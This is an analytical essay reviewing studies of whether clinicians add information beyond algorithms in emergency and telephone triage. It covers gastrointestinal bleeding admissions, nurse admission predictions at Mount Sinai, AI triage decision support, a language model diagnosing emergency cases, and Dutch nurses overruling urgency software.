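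Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, Alur and colleagues found 42 in which swapping the doctors' decisions would raise the loss and 2 in which it would lower it. In each of these 44 pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one patient had an adverse outcome. These were the same patient in 42 pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, the doctors would do at least this well about once in 18 billion tries. With 1,000 shuffles, ExpertTest can show only that the probability is below 0.001.

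The result does not depend on how bad a miss is compared with a needless admission, because every swap that matters either adds one miss and one needless admission or removes one of each. The test measures only whether the doctors had extra information, not how much that information helped. The other 956 pairs gave no evidence either way, largely because the doctors admitted most patients.

With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which is not quite statistically significant. With all 1,808 possible pairs, it was 66 to 4, but 265 of those pairs did not match exactly, and doctors may treat patients with different inputs differently without any private information. In one of the researchers' simulations, the expert knew nothing beyond the inputs, but the test falsely detected extra knowledge every time everybody was paired. The result for 1,000 pairs avoids this problem because the nine inputs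 matched exactly in every pair.

### Whether the extra information was already in the record

Patients count as "identical" if their measurements fall into the same bands of the score. The score uses a six-point scale for haemoglobin and another for urea, but records pulse only as above or below a cut-off. If a doctor admitted a patient with a racing pulse and discharged an "identical" patient whose pulse was just above the cut-off, the doctor would appear to have private information, even though both pulse readings were on the chart.

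Alur and colleagues address this by repeating the test with the original measurements. No two patients then matched exactly, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar, and the split was 36 to 6. Matching patients on the total score alone gave 36 to 3. The doctors kept their advantage in both tests. The banded measurements had given a wider split, 42 to 2, which suggests that some of that advantage came from detail the banding had discarded, though counts of 2 and 6 are so small that the difference may be chance.

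These checks do not deal with recorded facts that the score omits, because both alternatives use the same nine characteristics. *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction* explains that AIMS65, another score for bleeding patients, uses age, mental state, the blood protein albumin and a measure of clotting. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score includes none of these, but a doctor can often find them in the file. *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* describes a review of 14 studies whose models used between four and 50 variables. Such a model might have told some of the 42 pairs apart without a doctor.

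The researchers give the example of blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely and is not part of the score. They point out that it may also be missing from the record of a patient who has had little contact with the health system. Other patients' records will include it, and a developer could add it to a model.

The test therefore supports the conclusion that no model trained on the nine banded inputs could reproduce everything the doctors' decisions revealed about the outcome, provided that admission did not itself affect what the records later showed. Alur and colleagues worded their finding this way in 2023. Their 2024 paper also compares patients who match only on the nine inputs, although it introduces the idea with patients whose whole electronic records are identical. Comparing patients with identical records would give much stronger evidence of what doctors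 learn at the bedside.

### Whether admission produces the outcome

The definition of an adverse outcome can also make doctors seem better at telling patients apart than they are. A procedure to stop the bleeding counts as an adverse outcome for an admitted patient, but a patient who is sent home can have one only by dying or coming back. Suppose two patients have the same ulcer, which would heal by itself in both. If one is admitted and a specialist finds and treats the ulcer, the decision to admit counts as correct. If the other recovers at home, the decision to discharge also counts as correct, although the patients did not differ.

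Missing return visits also make the doctors' performance look better than it was, because the researchers could see only returns to the same health system, which is the dominant one in its region but not the only one.

If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, admission would have to multiply the odds of a recorded adverse outcome by about 21 to produce a split of 42 to 2. If 2 per cent of the discharged patients had such an outcome, 30 per cent of otherwise identical admitted patients would need to have one purely because they were in hospital. That seems too much for overtreatment and missing returns to explain. The split of 36 to 6, however, requires only a sixfold increase in the odds, which would raise the rate from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. Together, recorded detail and the definition of the outcome could account for a good part of what looks like private information,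 even if neither could alone.

Emergency doctors decide whom to admit, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure. Alur and colleagues argue that this division of work, together with their data on patients who came back, greatly reduces the problem of selective labels. The division does stop an emergency doctor from making her own prediction come true by ordering the procedure, but the specialist still doesn't examine the patients who were sent home.

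In the 2024 paper, they also reply that a doctor's decision may influence later treatment but does not change whether the patient has the condition at that moment, or how severe it is. That is true of the bleeding itself, but nobody measured its severity in the patients who went home. The recorded outcome consists of procedures, deaths and returns, all of which can depend on whether the patient was in the hospital or at home. In 2023, Alur and colleagues had listed the effect of decisions on outcomes as an important limitation of the test.

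Later work supports that caution. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to decisions meant to change the outcome, using records from a trial of student advising at Georgia State University. Advisers had algorithmic warnings about students at risk and could choose among 20 kinds of help. Five kinds were statistically related to students' later results after the researchers controlled for the data an algorithm would have. However, the paper shows that such a relationship is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, which observational data alone cannot establish. Help that benefited every student equally would be associated with better results even if advisers gave it out at random. Admission could likewise be associated with more recorded procedures even if doctors chose at random between identical patients.

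### Patients whom simple models cannot tell apart

If the doctors do have extra information, a hospital needs to know which patients it matters for. Grouping patients by all nine inputs doesn't help much, because it splits the 2,893 patients whom the researchers used to build their models into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Grouping by the total score gives larger groups, and the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below 2. However, this shows only that the doctors add something to the score. A better model using the same inputs might make their contribution unnecessary.

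Alur and colleagues therefore look for groups in between, using what they call algorithmic indistinguishability. They choose a class of models, F, that a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients, S, is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model *f* in it:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The left side is the absolute value of the covariance between the model's prediction and the outcome within the group, and α is a small number. This means that no model in the class is much use for predicting which members of the group will have an adverse outcome, even if their inputs differ.

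For the bleeding patients, the class consisted of decision trees that apply at most three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether haemoglobin is below a certain level. The trees could use the nine inputs and the total score. The researchers combined many small trees into one predictor and stopped when no further tree of this kind could noticeably improve it within any band of predicted risk. These bands became the seven groups, replacing more than 5,000 possible combinations of inputs. Among the 724 patients held back for testing, doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within some of the groups, most clearly in the fourth.

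Three questions in a row is a low limit, and richer models might divide the groups further. The researchers say that more data would let them use a larger class of models. The method also suits other kinds of prediction. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents it in general form for tasks that include reading chest X-rays.

### A small gain in prediction

The theory promises that a doctor's judgment will help wherever it is related to the outcome within a group. For each group, the method fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. Alur and colleagues prove that its expected squared error meets this condition for every model in the class:

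error with the doctor ≤ error of the model − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

If the covariance between the outcome and the doctor's decision within the group is zero, the line is flat and the doctor's decision doesn't affect the prediction. If the covariance is large compared with α, the combination outperforms every model in the class. This guarantee applies to the whole population and assumes that someone has found suitable groups.

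Adding the doctor's decision improved predictions slightly for the 724 test patients. Predicting each group's average risk without that decision gave a mean squared error of 0.1442 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609). The error is the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the outcome was adverse and 0 if it was not. Including the doctor's decision lowered the mean squared error to 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541), a reduction of about 6 per cent that was not statistically significant.

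This result deserves as much weight as the 42 pairs. If 42 per cent of patients have an adverse outcome, assigning every patient a 42 per cent risk gives an error of about 0.244. The recorded inputs reduce that by about 0.10, and the doctors reduce it by a further 0.008. The data are compatible with no improvement from the doctors, but they don't rule out a useful one. Both errors come from the same 724 patients, so an interval for the difference between them would be a more sensitive test than comparing two overlapping intervals.

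The results are compatible because ExpertTest can detect a small amount of information given enough pairs, whereas the squared error is averaged over all patients, including the many for whom the doctor's decision adds nothing. The doctors admitted every patient in the highest-risk group, so their decisions could not distinguish one of those patients from another. A yes-or-no decision also leaves out most of what a doctor thinks. She may admit one man as a precaution and another because he looks close to collapse, but both appear in the data as "admit". Alur and colleagues show mathematically that their method can use richer input, such as free-text notes, but they had only the decisions for these patients.

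### Leaving one group to the doctor

A small average gain could still be valuable if a hospital used doctors' judgment only where it helped. Alur and colleagues considered policies that, for each group of patients, either admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor. With seven groups, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, such policies. They calculated what each policy would have done with the 724 test patients, and discarded any that another policy matched or beat on all three of missed patients, needless admissions and the share of decisions automated.

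Their most striking example defers to the doctor only in the fourth group and automates 86 per cent of decisions.

| | Patients with an adverse outcome who are admitted | Patients without one who are admitted | Decisions automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | 99.7% | 77.0% | None |
| Doctors decide for one group | 97.4% | 53.6% | 86% |

Per 1,000 patients, this policy would avoid about 136 needless admissions and miss about ten more people who needed care. It would be worthwhile only if one miss is less bad than about 14 needless admissions.

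Under existing guidelines, any algorithmic rule for these patients should reach a sensitivity of at least 99 per cent. The policy reaches only 97.4 per cent, and the researchers warn that it may be unsuitable for real decisions. The algorithm cannot tell patients apart within the groups it automates, so if it discharges a group, it also sends home the few members who will get worse. The doctors missed very few patients in any group, so nearly all of the policy's extra misses must come from automatic discharges. However, if 42 per cent of the test patients had adverse outcomes, the difference between sensitivities of 99.7 and 97.4 per cent is only about seven people.

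A more cautious policy automates the decision only for patients whose predicted risk is at least 90 per cent, and admits all of them. They make up 7.6 per cent of patients. The policy's error rates are the same as the doctors', because the doctors had admitted all of these patients anyway. The researchers reasonably suggest that automatic admission could guarantee prompt care for the sickest, but it would not have changed anyone's treatment in these data.

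The policy that defers in one group compares well with the doctors, but complementarity also requires it to beat the algorithm alone. A rule of admitting every patient with a score above 2 had a sensitivity of 97 per cent and admitted 57 per cent of patients without an adverse outcome. The deferring policy's figures of 97.4 and 53.6 per cent are only slightly better, and they come from a smaller set of patients, where a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Using the score alone would therefore achieve most of the reduction in needless admissions.

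Even this slight advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients whose results they report, so the best results are partly due to luck. "Automated" decisions also still involve a clinician, since someone has to ask whether the patient fainted and find out about black stools before the score can be calculated. To learn whether deferring in one group is worthwhile, a hospital would need to fix the policy in advance and compare it, on new patients, with a simple score cut-off that has the same sensitivity.

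## Emergency nurses alongside machine-learning triage

In the bleeding studies, researchers inferred the doctors' predictions from which patients the doctors admitted. Triage nurses at six emergency departments in Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, instead gave explicit predictions for two months in 2024. At the end of each triage, they answered "yes" or "no" to whether the hospital would admit the patient. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, compared these answers with a machine-learning model's predictions for the same 46,912 visits, and then combined the two.

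The purpose was to plan beds, since a hospital that knows at triage which patients will need a bed can start looking for one hours earlier. The model did not run live, so the 574 nurses made their predictions without it and could not override it. As in the bleeding studies, all the joint decisions were calculated from the records.

### Nurses, model and the two together

The model gives each patient a probability of admission, and the researchers choose a cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". The table includes two of their cut-offs. The nurses' counts are calculated from their sensitivity and specificity, and the last row is for a rule that predicts no admissions.

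| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed admissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% | about 3,210 | about 5,400 |
| Model, cut-off 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 2,668 | 4,195 |
| Model, cut-off 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% | 4,986 | 1,230 |
| "No" for everyone | 80.6% | 0% | 100% | 9,123 | 0 |

At the lower cut-off, the model correctly predicted about 540 more of the 9,123 admissions than the nurses did and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms. A hospital that can use only one set of predictions should therefore prefer these to the nurses', however it weighs the two kinds of error. Accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the difference because the departments sent four out of five patients home, so the nurses' accuracy of 81.6 per cent is only one point better than predicting that nobody would be admitted.

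Nover and colleagues combined the two sources by treating the nurse's answer as a vote and predicting admission if more than half of the votes favoured it. This method was 86.2 per cent accurate, compared with 86.7 per cent for the model alone, and made roughly 250 more errors. Mount Sinai's press release *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* described this as surprising and as a sign that the AI system alone was a strong predictor.

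The vote was a crude way to use the nurses' answers. For this test the researchers set the model's cut-off at 50 per cent, where it misses more than half of all admissions. The 70.8 per cent sensitivity that they compare with the nurses' comes from the 30 per cent cut-off. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, "more than half" meant that both had to predict admission. The nurse could then overrule an admission the model predicted but could not add any of the 4,986 patients it had missed. If the model's two component programs voted separately, her answer affected the result only when they disagreed.

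Suppose the model gives a patient a 45 per cent chance of admission and the nurse answers "yes". Across all patients, nurses answered "yes" about 4.5 times as often for those the hospital admitted as for those it sent home. Much of the information in the nurse's answer may already be reflected in the model's score. But even if the ratio were only 1.5 among patients with the same score, the chance of admission would rise to 55 per cent, and "yes" would be the better prediction. A rule that requires both the nurse and the model to predict admission would still give "no".

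A fairer test would add the nurse's answer to the model's inputs, or check whether, among patients with the same score, the hospital admitted more of those whose nurse had answered "yes". The methods section describes a step towards this, comparing admission rates when both the nurse and the model predicted admission with rates when only one did, but the results section reports only the vote's accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that this vote did not help, but much weaker evidence that the nurses knew nothing useful beyond the model's score.

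### The nurse's observations inside the model

The model averages the probabilities from two components. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, uses the structured fields: age, race, sex, vital signs, main complaint, past diagnoses, and the number of earlier visits and hospital stays. Bio-Clinical BERT, a language model trained on medical text, uses the free-text triage notes.

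Nurses write those notes, so if a nurse records that a patient is grey, sweating and too breathless to finish a sentence, the model has her observations and they are no longer known only to her. The structured fields also include the patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, and *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* explains that this level depends partly on the triage nurse's clinical judgment. At Mount Sinai, the level was one of the three strongest single predictors, along with past diagnoses and age.

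This affects any test of the nurse's contribution. In the earlier example of 100 patients with the same score, her cue separated those at high risk from those at low risk. If she writes the cue in her note and the model uses it correctly, the model separates them without her answer. Her "yes" or "no" then adds nothing, and a researcher who tested only that answer would wrongly conclude that she contributed nothing.

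The results in the table's "model" row therefore depend on nurses as well as software. A hospital cannot tell from them how well the model would do if patients typed their own complaints into a terminal and no nurse looked at them.

It is hard to say how much of what the nurse observed reaches the model through the notes. The text component alone had an AUC of 0.862, nearly as high as the structured component's 0.875, and the two together reached 0.894. But a triage note also records why the patient came and what happened beforehand, and a clerk could take down much of that. To isolate the nurse's own observations, researchers would have to train a second model without the notes and the severity level, and measure how much more the nurse's answer improved that model than the full one.

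Results from an older model suggest that admission is fairly predictable before anyone looks at the patient. *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) reports an AUC of about 0.87 from patients' histories alone, about the same from triage information alone, and about 0.92 from both. Adding triage information to the history improved prediction, but the history was already predictive enough to limit the gain.

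Notes also contain only what someone writes down. A language model given Richard's triage note would have missed how ill he looked, just as the practitioner did. Nover and colleagues dropped about 283,000 visits from their dataset because the text was incomplete, so their results apply to patients with usable notes. Where nurses write less, perhaps because the department is crowded, the notes leave out more of what they know, and asking them for a prediction should be more useful.

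### What a yes or no leaves out

A nurse's "yes", like a doctor's decision to admit, does not show how sure she was, though her confidence seems to be informative. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron and co-authors in which nurses predicted admission correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. They did worse overall than a simple objective score, but better than the score when they were more confident. Cameron and co-authors suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they were certain. This is close to Dawes, Faust and Meehl's advice to override a formula less often.

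Data from routine work show that nurses also differ in how readily they predict admission. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) examined 134,891 visits to a community emergency department in Ontario between 2019 and 2024. The department asked nurses to predict admission on the triage screen so that staff such as occupational therapists and discharge planners could see the right patients early. The nurses had no special training, got no feedback, and did not think anyone was studying them.

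The nurses identified only 36.6 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 64.8 per cent at Mount Sinai. Their accuracy was still higher, at 85.8 per cent, because a smaller share of their patients needed admission. Predicting that no patient needed admission would have been right 86.3 per cent of the time.

The gap in sensitivity exaggerates the difference in how well the two groups of nurses could predict admission. The Ontario nurses answered "yes" for about 10 per cent of patients and the Mount Sinai nurses for about 24 per cent. A "yes" from an Ontario nurse was, if anything, stronger evidence than one from a Mount Sinai nurse, though a "no" was weaker evidence. In Ontario, "yes" was 5.8 times as common among patients who needed admission as among the rest, compared with 4.5 times at Mount Sinai. The odds ratio, which takes both answers into account and depends less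 on how often nurses say "yes", was about 8.6 in Ontario and 11 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai nurses probably did predict somewhat better, but a good part of the gap in sensitivity comes from how sure each group had to be before saying "yes".

Attention from managers and researchers may explain some of the rest. In Ontario, sensitivity reached 53 per cent in April 2019, soon after the question was introduced, and later fell as low as 28 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that nurses predicted better while managers were introducing the question. Mount Sinai told all its triage nurses about the study, so they may have predicted better than they would in an ordinary month. Ontario nurses left out the prediction for 17 per cent of visits. They may have skipped the patients they were least sure about, which would make the Ontario figures look better too.

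Some nurses in Ontario identified none of their patients who needed admission, and others identified all of them. The share of "yes" answers that proved right ranged from 18 to 91 per cent. Chance accounts for some of this variation, since the comparison included nurses with as few as 50 predictions. Only about seven of 50 typical patients need admission. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that doctors should pay particular attention to the nurses who predict well. A hospital would first have to check that those nurses still did better on new patients. The vote at Mount Sinai gave all 574 nurses the same weight, so it could not benefit from any who were unusually good.

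The Ontario nurses identified relatively more of the admissions among patients with confusion, altered consciousness, strange behaviour or problems with their welfare. These problems are easier to see in person than to detect from vital signs, so the nurses may have used information that a model would lack. They may also have said "yes" more often for these patients because they knew that hospitals admit many of them. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare the nurses with a model, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

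### Why admission is a weak test of urgency

Admission is the right outcome for planning beds, but it has several weaknesses as a test of whether a nurse can spot a dangerously ill patient.

Hospitals often discharge urgent patients and admit patients who are not urgent. In Mount Sinai's records from 2019 to 2024, half of the admitted patients had the middle severity level, and more than a third of patients at the most urgent level were not admitted. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day, while a frail person with nobody at home may need a bed but no immediate treatment. Mount Sinai also did not count a stay in the emergency department's observation unit as an admission, so a nurse who correctly thought a patient too ill to go home would be counted as wrong if the patient spent the night there.

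Doctors decide whether to admit patients, and they can be mistaken. If a triage nurse had predicted admission for Mrs A on her first visit, the prediction would have counted as wrong because the hospital sent her home. Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting patients as admissions if they returned within 30 days and the hospital then admitted them, even for an apparently unrelated reason. They also counted deaths in the department and transfers to other hospitals as admissions. Correcting for returns made little difference to sensitivity, which was 36.6 per cent with the correction and 38.9 per cent without it.

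Admission is also so common that a model's overall accuracy in predicting it barely reflects rare emergencies. In a sample of 46,912 visits, if nurses noticed 47 people with a torn aorta or early sepsis whom the model had overlooked, accuracy would change by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. A study of rare, serious deterioration would give those patients proper weight. Researchers have done this on hospital wards. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Romero-Brufau and co-authors, whose title reports that nurse worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours.

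### A triage tool in live use

Nurses in three emergency departments of one American health system have seen recommendations from triage software that predicts serious illness. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., NEJM AI, 2025) compared the 180 days before each department introduced the software with the 180 days after.

Levin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool works in a later economic analysis of the same departments. Its inputs are age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates three risks:

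- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital;
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient should go next;
- admission to hospital.

If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the two most urgent levels. Otherwise the risk of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation in words, and can choose a different level.

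The tool's inputs exclude free-text notes and any severity level the nurse has already chosen. It therefore lacks what she sees unless that shows in the vital signs or the recorded complaint. This makes the tool a better setting than the Mount Sinai study for learning whether nurses can improve on software, provided someone measures the right thing.

The clearest changes were in patient flow. Nurses placed 35.4 per cent of visits in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9 per cent, and 39.7 per cent in the middle level, down from 48.8 per cent. More patients could therefore go to fast-track areas. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

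*What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press article about the study, says that nurses with the tool were also more attentive to patients who needed critical interventions such as surgery or intensive care. The share of visits rated at levels 1 and 2 fell slightly, from 27.3 to 24.9 per cent, so better detection of serious illness would mean that nurses were sorting patients more accurately, rather than rating more of them as urgent.

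The before-and-after comparison may reflect changes other than the tool. The 180 days before and the 180 days after fall in different halves of the year, when different illnesses are common, and the number of visits grew by 9.6 per cent. A single outside event is less likely to explain the results, because the departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Employees of the tool's vendor co-wrote the economic analysis. The increase in low-urgency ratings is safe only if few of the extra patients at levels 4 and 5 became seriously ill, which needs a separate check because a shorter average stay cannot show it.

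The study compares nurses who had the tool with nurses who did not, so it cannot show whether the nurses improved on the tool's recommendations. To find out, a hospital could calculate how many critically ill patients nurses would have caught, and how many patients they would have over-triaged, if they had followed every recommendation.

### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed seldom

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who usually agreed with the tool to those who seldom did. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports the researchers' caution that the nurses who often agreed may have had greater clinical acumen, so better results in that group don't necessarily show that overrides do harm.

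A hypothetical example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Two nurses each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are critically ill. The software alone would catch 40 of the 50 in each group, and over-triage is the same throughout.

| | Agrees with software | Critically ill patients caught | Caught if she had always followed the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 95% | 45 | 40 |
| Nurse B | 80% | 42 | 40 |

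Nurse B's overrides are less useful than Nurse A's, but on balance they still help. If she always followed the software, she would catch two fewer patients than she does now. A manager might still tell her to follow it because Nurse A agrees with it more and catches more patients.

Comparing the results of two nurses who agree with the software at different rates does not show whether their overrides were right, because that depends on the individual patient. Even if patients were assigned to the nurses at random, the difference in results would reflect every difference between the nurses, including their experience and how well they take a history. Nurses can also agree with the software without deferring to it. A skilled nurse and good software will often reach the same triage level independently because both are right, and this is recorded as agreement even if the nurse never looked at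 the screen. An overall rate also combines upward and downward overrides, which have very different consequences when they are wrong.

To judge nurses' overrides, a hospital would need to record the level the nurse chose before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation, the final level and the reason for any change. It would also have to follow every patient, including those who went home. It could then compare patients whose level a nurse changed with patients who had the same recommendation and similar risks but whose level was left unchanged. Some correct upward overrides would still look unnecessary because prompt treatment prevented harm, so the hospital would also have to look at what staff found and treated. The same kind of records would help to assess telephone and video triage, where clinicians also overrule software.

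### A language model and two physicians with the same text

In a widely noticed *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported a result that seems to favour software even more strongly. They gave 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department to two experienced physicians and to o1, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, judged whether each list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

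| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model found the diagnosis in nine more cases than one physician and 13 more than the other. Its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two cases by admission, when the record was much fuller.

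The two physicians never met the patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists what they and the model had at the triage stage: age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival, first vital signs, the triage nurse's note, her urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. Both therefore depended on the observations the nurse had written down and had no other information. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stresses that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. The experiment used real records, but it tested how skillfully the model and the physicians interpreted them, not what a doctor would add after seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues similarly emphasize that they measured only text-based performance,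 and that clinicians routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is.

The task also differs from triage. A nurse can send a grey, sweating man straight to the resuscitation area without knowing what is wrong with him, and the researchers acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on the exact diagnosis. The physicians were specialists in internal medicine, and the sample included only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so it excluded anyone the emergency department had wrongly sent home.

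The same paper includes results from older experiments in which physicians could consult a language model about written cases. On six diagnostic cases, the median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4, 74 per cent for physicians with conventional resources and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. On five cases about treatment decisions, the medians were 41, 34 and 42 per cent respectively. Physicians with GPT-4 did not score higher than GPT-4 alone in either experiment. They had no patient in front of them, so they had no information beyond the written case and could add only their skill at interpreting it.

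## Clinicians who overrule software in telephone and video triage

A nurse on the telephone can hear how a caller breathes and speaks, and can ask a relative how he looks, but she can't see that he has turned grey. A doctor on a video call can see the patient but can't take a pulse. Remote reviewers therefore have only some of the information that bedside reviewers have and the software lacks, so it is less clear that they can improve on the software.

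The kind of software also matters. Rule-based software follows questions and urgency levels that experts wrote in advance, whereas a learned model makes predictions based on past records. Most of the evidence on remote triage concerns rule-based software. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four prospective studies of tools that real patients had used, and all four tools were rule-based. Three of the studies compared the tool's advice with a nurse's or doctor's and took the clinician's view as correct. Such studies can't show whether clinicians improve on software, because they count every disagreement as the software's mistake. To test that, researchers need to find out what was actually wrong with the patient, as a group in Utrecht has done for several thousand Dutch callers.

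### Dutch nurses and a rule-based urgency tool

When doctors' practices in the Netherlands are closed, patients telephone an out-of-hours centre. A triage nurse chooses one of 56 main complaints in the Netherlands Triage Standard and enters the caller's answers to questions into software, which recommends an urgency level. U1 means an ambulance within 15 minutes, U2 a doctor within an hour, U3 within three hours and U4 within a day, while U5 means advice by telephone. An expert panel wrote the rules, basing them partly on the Manchester system. The nurse can change the level, and often consults the supervising general practitioner (GP) before doing so.

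Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, studied 1,269 people whose symptoms suggested a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke. They listened to recordings of the calls and got the final diagnoses from the patients' GPs. Nurses had changed the software's urgency level in 42.6 per cent of calls, and they raised it in two-thirds of those cases.

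The same group examined 2,023 callers with chest discomfort. Nurses overruled the software in 13.2 per cent of those calls, and about five in six of these changes raised the urgency. The override rate looks much lower than the one for strokes, but it seems to include only changes between high urgency (U1 and U2) and low urgency, because upward changes minus downward ones come to 8.8 per cent of callers, which exactly matches the rise in the share with high urgency.

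Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, repeated the exercise with 1,833 breathless adults. Nurses changed 30 per cent of the urgency levels, and 59 per cent of those changes were downward.

The table compares the software's rating with the final rating. A "serious event" is a heart attack, a stroke or another life-threatening condition. For suspected stroke, it also includes TIAs. The last two rows are derived from the published counts and percentages.

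| | Chest discomfort | Suspected stroke | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers with a serious event | 14% | 55% | 17% |
| Sensitivity, software then final | 73%, 86% | 72%, 86% | 56%, 54% |
| Specificity, software then final | 43%, 34% | 48%, 40% | 61%, 65% |
| Ratings that matched the diagnosis | 47%, 42% | 61%, 65% | 60%, 63% |
| Odds ratio | 2.0, 3.1 | 2.3, 4.1 | 2.0, 2.2 |

For chest discomfort, the nurses' changes gave high urgency to about 35 more of the 285 people with a serious event, but also to about 143 more people without one, so the final ratings matched the diagnosis less often than the software's did. As in the earlier example of the nurse and the grey patients, the changes could still have reduced total harm if missing a serious event is more than about four times as bad as treating someone as urgent unnecessarily.

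A "miss" in these studies usually meant a delay. After the nurses' changes, 41 people with chest discomfort who had a serious event were still rated low urgency, but 36 of them were at U3, so a doctor was due to see them within three hours. That wait is dangerous during a heart attack, but much safer than advice to stay at home.

The overrides look better for suspected strokes. They produced about 100 more adequate ratings among people with a serious event and about 45 more false alarms among the rest. However, the scoring favoured upward changes. Erkelens and colleagues accepted U3 as fast enough for a TIA or minor stroke, so moving one of these callers from U4 to U3 counted as a success. The same change for someone with migraine didn't count as a false alarm, because only U1 and U2 ratings did.

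Erkelens and colleagues conclude that the nurses made triage safer without compromising efficiency, because the confidence intervals for the two specificities overlap. That overlap is weak evidence that efficiency did not fall, because both figures come from the same callers. Spek and colleagues used a test designed for paired ratings, and in their larger sample, a change in specificity half as large as the one in Erkelens and colleagues' study was statistically significant.

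For breathless callers, the overrides avoided about 63 false alarms and missed five more serious events, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the overrides were worthwhile only if one missed event is less bad than about 13 false alarms. Even after the nurses' overrides, 140 of the 305 breathless people with a serious event were still rated low urgency.

These studies avoid much of the selective-labels problem because the researchers followed callers through their GPs' records for about a month, including those nobody had sent to hospital. The studies also used a diagnosis as the outcome, and prompt treatment doesn't usually remove the diagnosis of a heart attack, even if it prevents a deterioration. TIA symptoms often disappear quickly, though, so a doctor who sees the patient within an hour may recognise a TIA that nobody would have diagnosed the next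 day. This would make upward overrides look more accurate than they were. The final diagnosis was missing for a quarter of the stroke recordings, although those callers resembled the others.

All three studies compare the final rating with the software's. None included nurses working without the software, so they can't show whether the combination was also better than the nurses alone.

### What nurses hear

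For *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020), researchers interviewed 24 triage nurses at nine Dutch centres and played each one a recording of a call she had taken about a possible heart problem. The nurses interpreted tone of voice and shortness of breath, and formed a mental image of the patient to make up for not being able to see them. One described a woman who breathed fast, sounded hurried and did not listen properly to the questions. Another said she pictured how the patient was sitting and the colour of their skin.

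Only the voice and the breathing are new evidence. If a nurse imagines a grey face because the caller is panting, giving weight to both the panting and the imagined colour would count the same evidence twice. She can learn his real colour by asking someone in the room. In the stroke study, someone other than the patient made about three-quarters of the calls, so there was often a witness. Yet only 255 of the 1,269 calls included information about whether the patient was pale.

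How a patient sounds can also lead a nurse to lower the urgency. One nurse said the software assigns U1 as soon as a patient reports severe breathlessness, but if he doesn't sound breathless, she asks the GP whether she can choose a lower level. Others used what they knew about the caller's circumstances. A nurse said that people from one postcode rarely called because they had no insurance, so she took it seriously when they did.

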